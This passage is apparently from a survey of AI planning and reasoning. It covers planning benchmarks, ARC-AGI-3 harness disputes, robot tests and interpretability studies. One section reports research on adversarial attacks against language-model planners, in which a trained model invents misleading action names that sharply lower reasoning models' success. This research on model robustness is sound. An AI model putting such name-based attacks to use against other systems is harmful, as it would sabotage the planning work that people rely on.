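The four-step plan above begins with "feast" (lift one block off another) and ends with "overcome" (stack one block on another). A classical planner treats the two versions as the same problem, but GPT-4's success rate fell to 4.3% with these names and to 2% with random strings. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that its original score came more from pattern matching than from reasoning. The drop is good evidence that GPT-4 depended on the familiar words. It doesn't show how people would do on Mystery Blocksworld, though a patient person could write out a table like the one above and translate the problem back.

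Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) concluded in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that language models cannot plan by themselves or check plans. This still held for newer models. Claude 3 Opus solved 59.3% of the Blocksworld problems without being shown an example, but none of the 600 Mystery problems. When GPT-4 was asked to criticize its own work, it got worse at colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour, because it failed to recognize correct answers and replaced them.

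Kambhampati and colleagues also argued on theoretical grounds that a language model can't be doing principled reasoning, because it takes the same time to produce each token however hard the question is. The theorems on written steps weaken this argument, since a model that writes more tokens does more computation. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that asking for step-by-step working changes the original prompt. That reply doesn't apply to reasoning models, which write out their working without being asked.

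### Pairing a model with external checkers

The same paper proposes LLM-Modulo, a way to use language models despite these weaknesses. The model suggests a plan, and separate programs or human experts check it. If a checker finds a fault, such as a false precondition at the third step, the system adds that criticism to the prompt and the model tries again. The loop ends when every checker accepts the plan. The model can also help write the description of the actions, which experts then correct.

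The checkers guarantee that any plan the system returns is valid according to the problem description, but the system may return no plan at all if the model never suggests a valid one. A valid plan can also fail in practice if the description is incomplete or wrong. For example, if the description of a delivery problem leaves out fuel, the checkers may approve a plan in which the truck runs out of fuel halfway.

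### Gemini against the classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested whether the claim still held. They first released the study in November 2025, and a later revision includes Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. These problems are much larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model received the PDDL files, solved examples from two other domains and a short checklist. It had one attempt at each problem, without tools. VAL checked the plans, and any valid plan counted.

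The three classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. LAMA is a common baseline, and DecStar and Scorpion Maidu had each won a track of the 2023 competition.

| Domain (45 problems each) | Best classical planner | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches for children with allergies) | 31 | 44 | 40 |
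| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (an elevator carrying passengers) | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (planetary vehicles collecting data) | 34 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 38 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 |

Gemini solved 245 of the 360 problems, and Scorpion Maidu, the best single planner, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205, one more than LAMA. GPT-3.5 had solved none and GPT-4.1 had solved only 20, so the models had improved very quickly.

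Gemini's lead of 11 problems, from one attempt at each, is too small to establish that it is the better planner. The classical planners also have different strengths. Their best scores in the table add up to 253, so a user who ran all three would solve at least that many problems, more than Gemini did. But the result refutes the general claim that language models cannot plan, at least if reasoning models count as language models.

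Gemini did best in domains with repetitive plans, such as Childsnack and Spanner, while the planners kept a clear lead in Miconic, Rovers and Sokoban. Every planner solved all 45 Miconic problems, so finding a plan there must be fairly easy, but the plans can be very long, with up to 1,438 steps for LAMA. Some of Gemini's nine failures there may therefore have been errors in execution. Still, GPT-5 produced a valid Miconic plan with 1,729 steps. A model would need a per-step accuracy of about 99.96% to produce a valid plan of that length half the time, but one success doesn't show how often GPT-5 could do it.

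Corrêa and colleagues then replaced all the names with random strings. Gemini's total fell only from 245 to 231, while GPT-5's fell from 205 to 152 and DeepSeek-R1's from 157 to 93. Gemini wrote much more reasoning on these versions, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

Gemini's reasoning also showed that it had often recognized the disguised domains. For example, it identified Sokoban from the rules for pushing things around a grid. It regularly recognized Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four domains. Its total fell by seven problems in each group of four. If recognition explained its high score, its performance should have held up better in the domains it recognized. Simple recall is therefore an unlikely explanation, though Gemini could have used a familiar method without naming the domain.

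The models used far more computing power than the planners. A classical planner runs on one processor core and solves many of these problems in seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory. Planners also remain well ahead at finding the shortest plan, according to Corrêa and colleagues. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table first, which wastes moves. Gemini solved most of the problems, but its plans are not guaranteed to be valid, so there is still a case for using an external checker.

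### Names chosen to mislead

Replacing an action's name with a random string hides its meaning, but a misleading name might impair planning more. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent misleading names. They used the kind of reinforcement learning DeepSeek used for R1, rewarding the model when another model failed to find a plan and for choosing names far in meaning from the originals. They used a conventional solver to confirm that each renamed problem was still solvable.

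The table shows how often two reasoning models found a valid plan in a single attempt. The first two tasks take place on a simple grid.

| Task | Model | Original names | Random English words | Names from the trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a key and unlock a door | DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| | o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% |
| Go to an object | DeepSeek-R1 | 97% | 94% | 29% |
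| | o4-mini | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| Blocksworld | DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| | o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% |

The trained attacker usually lowered scores much more than random words did, although it hardly made Blocksworld harder for o4-mini. The models understood the renamed problems better than these scores suggest. When Obadinma and Zhu asked R1 to guess the ordinary meaning of each name from the rules, it recovered most of them and then usually solved the translated problem. R1 could therefore work out what the names stood for, but it often failed to do so while also planning.

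External help did not reliably solve the problem. With a checker's feedback and up to three attempts, R1 solved 76% of the Blocksworld problems under attack but only 27% of the door problems. In another arrangement, the model first translated the problem into a form that a conventional solver could handle. R1's success on the door task then fell from 98% to 3% because the model gave the solver the wrong problem.

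These attacks show how badly a model can do when someone picks the names to make it fail, while Corrêa and colleagues' random strings are closer to a test of average performance. Obadinma and Zhu also described the problems in English rather than the PDDL used by Corrêa and colleagues. Obadinma and Zhu's two main target models date from 2025, and they did not test Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been much less sensitive to random strings than R1.

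### Sliding tiles and satellites

Sliding-tile puzzles contain few names that could help or mislead a model. The 8-puzzle has eight numbered tiles and a gap on a three-by-three board, and the player slides tiles into the gap until they are in order. Only 181,440 positions are reachable from any start, so a computer can search all of them quickly. In November 2025, researchers reported that four language models without tools often made illegal moves or kept returning to earlier positions. Feedback helped some of them, but the successful solutions were often long and indirect.

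The researchers then had a separate program supply the legal moves at each turn, so the models only had to choose among them. None of the models solved any puzzles this way. They therefore had trouble choosing moves that led toward the goal, as well as keeping track of the board. Choosing one move at a time may also have made it harder to follow a longer plan, so the result doesn't show how well these models could plan in every format.

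Satellite scheduling is closer to practical work, and the quality of a plan matters as well as its validity. *AstroReason-Bench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five kinds of scheduling problem, in which satellites have limited power and storage and need time to turn. The models could write and run Python code and query a simulator, unlike those in Corrêa and colleagues' study. Each problem had five cases, and the models had two hours for each case.

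Conventional optimization clearly beat the models on two of the five problems. One was to allocate time on the antennas that communicate with deep-space missions. The best model scored 0.53 on a scale of unmet requests, where zero is best, and the best conventional method scored 0.30. The other was to have satellites revisit their targets as often as possible. The best model left an average gap of 18.8 hours between visits, compared with 13.7 hours for the conventional method.

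The models did better than the conventional methods on the other three problems, but neither did well. For example, the best model obtained 18% of the required stereo images, which need two photographs of the same place from different angles, while the conventional methods obtained none. Wang and colleagues had not tuned the conventional methods and limited each run to about 20 minutes, so these results are weak evidence of what specialized software could do.

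The models' mistakes are more informative than their scores. One problem was to relay signals between ground stations on different continents. Most models looked for one satellite visible from both stations, which the curvature of the Earth usually rules out. DeepSeek V3.2 then concluded that the task was impossible. Only Kat Coder Pro passed the signal from one satellite to another, in two of five cases. In another problem, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose strips of ground to photograph without checking which way the satellites flew, and covered nothing. In a rerun of one case with a separate planning stage and a hint to think about how to divide the area, it covered 8%.

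In both cases the models committed to an approach before they had learned enough, and executing it more accurately would not have helped. Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller, cheaper models from late 2025, and expected stronger models or better harnesses to do better.

### How small models learn to plan

Researchers can't easily tell where a commercial model's planning ability comes from, because its developer doesn't publish the training data. They can avoid this problem by training small models from scratch. In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) built artificial worlds about alchemy, farming and electronics, in which a model combines items according to recipes. Some recipes need ingredients that the model has to make first, so the researchers could control how long a plan had to be.

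Models that wrote down how each action would change the state of the world handled long plans better than models that predicted only the next action. Training on single steps was not enough for a model to combine them into long plans, but adding a few long examples helped considerably. Examples containing poor decisions seriously hurt performance, because errors accumulate over a long plan.

Reinforcement learning after this first stage helped only under some conditions. Some models already planned well enough not to need it, while for others the plans were too long or the earlier training too poor for it to work. Men and colleagues found that learning from a good teacher model's token-by-token predictions worked under a wider range of conditions.

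The information available to a model while it plans also matters. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, gave small models an external memory divided into blocks. At each step the model reads only one block, writes any new instructions into other blocks, outputs its moves and selects which block to read next. The models solved more than 99% of new problems in Blocksworld and in a puzzle about sorting a stack of pancakes by flipping the top part.

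On Tower of Hanoi with up to 15 disks, the models averaged 92%. Most of their errors came from arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers. When Futuhi and Sturtevant arranged the memory so that the model always read the top block, it no longer had to calculate where to read next, and it solved puzzles with up to 20 disks.

They also prove a lower bound on how often a long computation of this kind goes wrong. Suppose a model makes an error at each step with probability *ε*, and recovers from an error with probability at most *c*. As the number of steps grows, the probability that its current result is wrong is eventually at least

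*ε* ÷ (*ε* + *c*)

If *ε* is 0.1% and *c* is 0.9%, the bound is 10%. In their theoretical account of ordinary models, irrelevant text builds up until each step is little better than a random guess, and the bound rises to about 99%. But that figure applies to unlimited length, and the largest models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment hardly declined over 100 turns of correct history.

Futuhi and Sturtevant's models learned procedures that people had designed, such as the inefficient one for Blocksworld. The experiment is good evidence that a transformer can learn to carry out a planning method reliably on new problems, but it doesn't show that a transformer can invent one.

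A model can also learn a method that works on almost every problem and still fail on the easiest ones. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) describes a small transformer trained on the 15-puzzle, a larger version of the 8-puzzle. Bhatia used a teacher program to solve a million random boards, wrote each board and its solution as a string of tokens, and trained the model to predict the next token. On 3,000 new boards, the model reproduced the teacher's solution exactly on 2,996 and found a different solution on two more. It can't have memorized the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion solvable boards.

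Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from being solved. The model made a few wrong moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so the million training boards probably included none this easy. Every training solution did pass through nearly solved boards, however, so the model had learned what to do in those positions after a long series of moves, but not when a puzzle started there.

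Adding easy boards to the training data would probably fix this failure, if the developer knew they were missing. Bhatia's model was trained with only one puzzle and one teacher, so large models are not necessarily as narrow. Gemini's results on disguised problems that it showed no sign of recognizing suggest that it is much less narrow.

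## Experiments in unfamiliar interactive environments

In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, whereas a formal planning problem includes both in the prompt. The best model scored 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, and people disagreed about which score reflected the model's ability.

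### What the games test

*ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that a player needs. Exploration, or acting to get information, is needed because the opening screen contains no explanation. Modelling is turning observations into rules for predicting what a move will do. Goal-setting is working out what to aim for. Planning and execution, listed as one ability, means finding a route to the goal and changing it when a move has an unexpected result. The older ARC grid puzzles mainly tested modelling, since they supplied the examples and the task.

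The designers tried to remove other sources of difficulty. The games wait for each move, so quick reflexes don't help. They never show letters, numbers, familiar pictures or conventions such as green for "go", and they draw only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and creatures with goals. Random key presses may occasionally win the easy first level, but the designers wanted them to win other levels less than once in 10,000 tries.

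The benchmark has 135 games. The 25 public games show people what it is like, but they are easier than the other 110 and deliberately different from them. The foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its competition.

Human testers came to a centre in San Francisco, where they got no instructions and one attempt at each game. In total, 486 members of the public tried 414 candidate games. Ten people attempted each game, and the foundation considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. As with ARC-AGI-2, the claim that humans can solve 100% of the benchmark means only that some people can solve each game. Successful attempts took a median of about eight minutes.

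### Scoring by the number of actions

The score depends on how many actions a player needs as well as on which levels it completes. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. An AI system's score is

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

In the paper's example, the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI takes 100, so it scores (10 ÷ 100)², or 1%. Without the square, it would score 10%. An official run would end at 50 actions, because the foundation stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. Beating the baseline earns a little extra credit, but not enough to make up for unfinished levels.

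Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last contributes five fifteenths. Suppose people need 10 actions on every level, and an AI completes three levels before it gets stuck:

| Level | Weight | AI actions | Level score | Contribution to the game's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/15 | 10 | 100% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 2/15 | 20 | 25% | 3.3% |
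| 3 | 3/15 | 40 | 6.25% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 4/15 | not completed | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 5/15 | not reached | 0% | 0% |

The AI has finished more than half of the levels but scores about 11%. A system can therefore make a fair amount of progress and still score low, but the scores at launch were too low for this to matter much. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. A model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, at a human pace, would have scored 6.7%.

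Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason for any length of time or run code before each move without affecting its score, while human testers had to stop after 30 minutes at most. The score therefore compares how much experience of a game people and models need to solve it, not how quickly or cheaply they do so.

### How GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 failed

ARC Prize reviewed 160 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%, to find out why models did so badly. According to *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, used coding agents to compare it with the models' reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

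Most often, a model identified what an action did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player turns a container and dips it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. By step 4, Opus had identified the key that rotated the container, and by step 6 it had observed another key applying the paint. It never combined these actions into a plan to point the container the right way and then dip it, and it scored zero.

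Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, including Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and Pong. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for Breakout and wasted its moves testing Breakout's rules. Comparing a new game with a familiar one is a sensible way to start, and people presumably do it too, but the models assumed from a slight visual resemblance that the whole game worked the same way.

Sometimes a model won a level without understanding it. The game ka59 has two characters and two target outlines. Opus wrongly believed that clicking teleported the active character, but the first level was forgiving enough that Opus completed it in 37 actions. The second level required the player to match shapes and push things. Opus kept clicking the targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

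A run can go wrong even after good discoveries, as happened in ar25, a game about reflection. Opus recognized at step 4 that movement was mirrored, and it completed the first level. In the second level, the player can also move the axis of reflection, which Opus discovered at step 227. It then began assuming rules that didn't exist, such as punching holes and having to flip something, and scored 0.15% on the game. GPT-5.5 also described the mirror effect, but instead of acting on it, it considered whether the game was Tetris, Frogger, Pong or Tower of Hanoi.

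ARC Prize concludes that Opus tended to settle on a confident but wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on any theory. The analysis doesn't count how often each failure occurred, so it is better evidence that these failures happen than of how much they lowered the scores. GPT-5.5's normal runs also didn't reveal its reasoning, so ARC Prize had to use separate runs in which it asked the model to describe its thinking.

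### What the harness discarded

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. After reading some of its runs, OpenAI's researchers concluded that much of the model's confusion came from the harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes it had written alongside them, but not the reasoning behind them.

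In the invented game with the sliding block, for example, the model might reason that the yellow wall will vanish after one more hit and plan a route through the gap. Under this harness, the next turn would begin with the record of past moves and the model's visible notes, but without that reasoning. If the notes didn't mention the wall, the model would have to work it out again.

The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 grids. By step 227 of a game, it no longer included the first moves.

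OpenAI changed two settings, retained reasoning and compaction. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation from one action to the next. Compaction replaces a conversation that has grown too long with a summary, instead of cutting off its beginning. With both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. In one game where no model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, Sol completed all six. OpenAI reports scores only for the two settings together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

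OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, and ARC Prize doesn't accept results on the public games as a measure of progress, because developers can prepare for those games. But the same model played the same games in both conditions, so the comparison is good evidence that the settings mattered.

It also changes how we should read the earlier analysis of failures. GPT-5.5 kept reconsidering what sort of game it was playing, as we would expect of a player that loses its reasoning after every move. Forgetting is a less convincing explanation for Opus, which held on to a wrong theory. Better memory didn't solve the whole problem for Sol either. With both settings on, it scored about ten points below the average human tester, whose score on the public games OpenAI estimates at 48%.

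Dropping old messages may do less harm when a model can store information elsewhere. ARC Prize (2026) gave first prize in its mid-year competition to The Duck, which uses a small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The Duck also discards its oldest messages, but it plays by writing and running Python, so it can keep facts about the game in program variables. Its developers, Tufa Labs, found that hand-made tools hurt the model's performance and that it did better when it improvised.

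### GPT-6 Astra's scores

The foundation tested GPT-6 Astra in both ways. Its Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that a model's own developer provides, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the semi-private games, with the cost of each run (here to the nearest thousand dollars):

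| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

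With the Standard harness, more reasoning mostly raised the score, but Astra scored twice as high with no private reasoning as with a little. This is possibly because a model without private reasoning writes its working in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort had little effect on the score, and runs at maximum effort were cheaper than at any other setting, probably because the model needed fewer turns.

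Astra's notes were unusually compact. In one game it wrote `Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west`, which records the turn, its position, that it was carrying nothing, and its direction. In another, it listed each control's coordinates next to its function, and wrote plans as a sequence of parts to lengthen or shorten. The foundation had seen other models do something similar, but less precisely. These notes connect an action to its effect on the whole scene, which is the kind of general rule that Opus 4.7 failed to form in cd82.

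In a separate setup, Astra could also write and run code. In tu93, a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find a way through the maze. It then added one program for combat, another to model the patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. This is a clear case of adaptive planning, but it doesn't allow a fair comparison with people because the human testers had no computer to help them.

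With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. The foundation had expected models to need many more actions than people, even once they could finish the games. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level on their first try, so Astra beat a typical successful player, but not necessarily the best one. The 99.9% run works out at about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

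### Which score measures the model

Astra's score of 99.9% has been widely compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW admits that its own earlier coverage made the same mistake. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

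The case for the Standard harness is that it treats all models alike. A developer's own memory features may improve its model's score without making the model better at understanding games, and nobody outside the company can read the reasoning that the Provider Adapter retains. ARC Prize also thinks that a generally intelligent system should be able to decide what to write down. It has good reason to distrust harnesses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a harness that scored 95.3% after the foundation deliberately filled it with human knowledge of the public games. A general harness with memory and code tools scored 5.2%.

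But retained reasoning and compaction contain no hints about the games, unlike a harness with human strategies built in. Human testers also remembered their thoughts from one move to the next. Deleting a model's reasoning after every action puts it at a disadvantage that no human tester had, and it doesn't match how OpenAI trains the model or how customers use it.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the Provider Adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW says it uses documented features any developer can call. Both can be true in a sense, because any paying OpenAI customer can turn the features on, but they don't work with other companies' models. Other models can also gain from a better harness. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and then cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, although clearing every level isn't the same as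 scoring 100%.

TNW's headline goes too far in crediting the harness instead of the model. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features in OpenAI's experiment and scored 38.3%, on easier games than the ones on which Astra scored 99.9%. The features alone therefore can't explain Astra's result, but Astra still needed them to reach its top score, since it scored 62.7% without them.

The Standard result is better for comparing models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter result is a better guide to what a customer would get. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now reports and labels both. The private games make memorized solutions unlikely, but neither score can rule out that Astra practised on large numbers of similar games, as the foundation suspects happened with the older ARC puzzles.

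OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may look back on Astra as the first artificial general intelligence, a system that can learn and reason as broadly as a person. ARC Prize declined to make that claim, mainly because the games are so restricted. Their rules are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and a player needs to see an effect only once to rely on it. Their goals are closed, so each level has a definite winning state and the player learns for certain when it has won. A person running a business or a scientific project has to act on noisy evidence and may never find out whether the goal was a good one.

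### Commercial games

Commercial video games are longer and more varied than the ARC games. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol has finished Pokémon FireRed using only screen images, beaten the card game Slay the Spire, and completed the first stages of Baba Is You, a puzzle game where the player changes the rules by pushing words around. People outside OpenAI ran and published these playthroughs, but OpenAI chose which ones to mention.

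The same model scored only 7.8% on the ARC games, which most testers could make progress with in a few minutes. OpenAI thinks the difference came largely from the harness. Prior knowledge is another likely reason. FireRed came out in 2004, and players have published complete guides to it, so a model may know where to go and what to do before it starts. The ARC games have no such guides, and their designers avoided resemblances to existing games.

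One of OpenAI's examples avoids part of this problem. The writer Ethan Mollick showed Sol winning a randomized daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game that came out after the model's training data ends, so the model can't have memorized the challenge. But the game is a sequel, its cards have text explaining what they do, and a single win doesn't show how often the model would succeed. Success in these games is good evidence that a model can carry a plan through many steps and adjust it to chance events, but weaker evidence that it can discover rules from scratch.

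### Controlling a robot

A robot has less room for error than a player in a turn-based game. A cup can slip, and a slightly wrong hand angle can make the next step impossible. Robots' Last Exam, whose first results were released on 28 November 2026, tests models on complete workflows, such as preparing a drink, in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses, laboratories and offices. The Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức reports that nine models attempted 16 of these workflows in two ways.

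In Agent Mode, models controlled free-floating grippers and a camera they could move anywhere. Claude Fable 5.2 completed five workflows, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. In Embodied Mode, the models controlled a simulated Astribot S1, a two-armed robot with ordinary physical limits, and none of the nine models completed any of the 16 workflows.

The models did better when the testers split the work into separate tasks and prepared the starting position for each. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, completing 46 of 80. Models could show this gap without planning badly. If a workflow consisted of five such tasks with independent outcomes, a model that succeeded at 46 in 80 tasks would finish about one workflow in 16. This estimate is rough because Kiến Thức doesn't specify which mode the separate tasks used. The gap between the modes is more informative because the work was the same in both,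 so most of the extra failures in Embodied Mode must have come from controlling the body. But even with floating grippers, the best model failed at 11 of the 16 workflows.

*OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) reports on ten simulated tasks that the research firm Artificial Analysis gave to nine models in November 2026. Each model had five practice runs per task and wrote code to direct a humanoid robot, while separate software kept the robot balanced. All nine models steered the robot through a warehouse perfectly. None got any laundry into a washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes. The models mainly had trouble grasping things. When they did put a box on a shelf, they always moved it by pressing it between the robot's palms.

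GPT-6 Astra was similarly uneven on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that it excelled at tasks that need some knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled to insert tubes into a rack. Specialized robot models had the opposite strengths. Astra briefly had the highest average, but it could have lost first place if RoboDojo had included a few more tasks requiring precision.

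As with ARC-AGI-3, the results depend heavily on the software between the model and the world. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they drive a robot's joints directly, but can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller that can already move the robot. *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a benchmark covering 47 robots, cites a similar finding from an earlier test, CaP-X, in which coding agents' success depended on the ready-made commands that designers gave them.

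Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment with real robot arms, in which Astra had to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in five of ten attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. The experimenters then gave it tools to adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, so the arms no longer had to wait for the model after every movement. The same model succeeded in all ten attempts, in a median of four minutes, and the average cost of running it fell from $164 to $13 per attempt.

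## Looking inside the network for reasoning and planning

A language model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas may work out that the state is Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. Or it may have learned to connect Dallas directly with Austin from similar sentences in its training data. The answer is the same either way, so researchers look inside the network for the intermediate step of identifying Texas.

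### How researchers test for an unwritten step

Researchers test for an internal step, in this case Texas, by examining the network's activations, the numbers each layer computes for each token. They look for a pattern that seems to represent Texas, change it, let the network finish its calculation, and compare the output with what they predicted. If the model does reach its answer through Texas, replacing that pattern with the one for California should make it answer "Sacramento".

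*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports this test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons usually respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers built a substitute for part of the network out of 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognizable concept. They traced how the features influenced one another and found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" activated features for Austin.

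The diagram describes the substitute model, so the researchers checked it against the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named the capitals of other states. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model took both steps while also using a shortcut.

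Finding a pattern in a network's activations is weak evidence that the network uses it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish and found the name of the language in its activations whatever the task. They then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Someone who had only read the activations would probably have assumed that the model was using the word "Spanish" in both tasks.

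A large enough change to a network's activations will disrupt almost any calculation, so a specific predicted answer such as "Sacramento" is much better evidence than just any wrong answer. Lindsey and colleagues' technique also guaranteed that some internal effects in their experiments would match the diagram, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output.

### Rhymes and sums

The same researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and let it finish the couplet. Its second line ended with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

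Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the words leading up to the rhyme so that they suited "habit". In 25 other poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. For example, a couplet about moonlight that had ended with "night" now ended with "the meadow's verdant green". The "green" intervention had no effect at other positions in the carrot poem.

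A model that outputs one token at a time can therefore choose a later word first and write towards it. This is planning on a very small scale, since the goal is one word in the same line. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Either their method missed some of these features or the model doesn't always plan.

For the sum 36 + 59, the diagram showed two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the total as roughly 92. The other found the last digit from what amounts to a memorized table, in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain sums from explanations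 in its training data, but learned to do them separately.

The researchers also tested the last-digit feature on an academic citation, where the model had to supply the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active again. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two 9s, the model's answer changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does arithmetic, and that the model can apply it where nothing in the text mentions addition. The experiment doesn't directly test the claim about Claude's explanation, which rests on the diagram.

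Lindsey and colleagues say that their diagrams gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are successes. Even these diagrams capture only a small fraction of what the model does. They also don't show how the model selects which earlier tokens each part of the network attends to, because the method treats those choices as fixed. The study shows that Claude sometimes takes steps that it doesn't write out, but not how often this happens.

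### Looking ahead in chess and Sokoban

Planning is easier to study in a network that plays a game, because researchers can calculate which future moves should affect its choice. Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, normally combines a network with a conventional search through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network assigns a probability to every legal move in a position in one pass.

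"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" uses about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version of it did not. In one, White gives up a knight, Black has to capture it, and White then delivers checkmate with a rook. Giving up the knight looks bad to a player who hasn't seen the checkmate.

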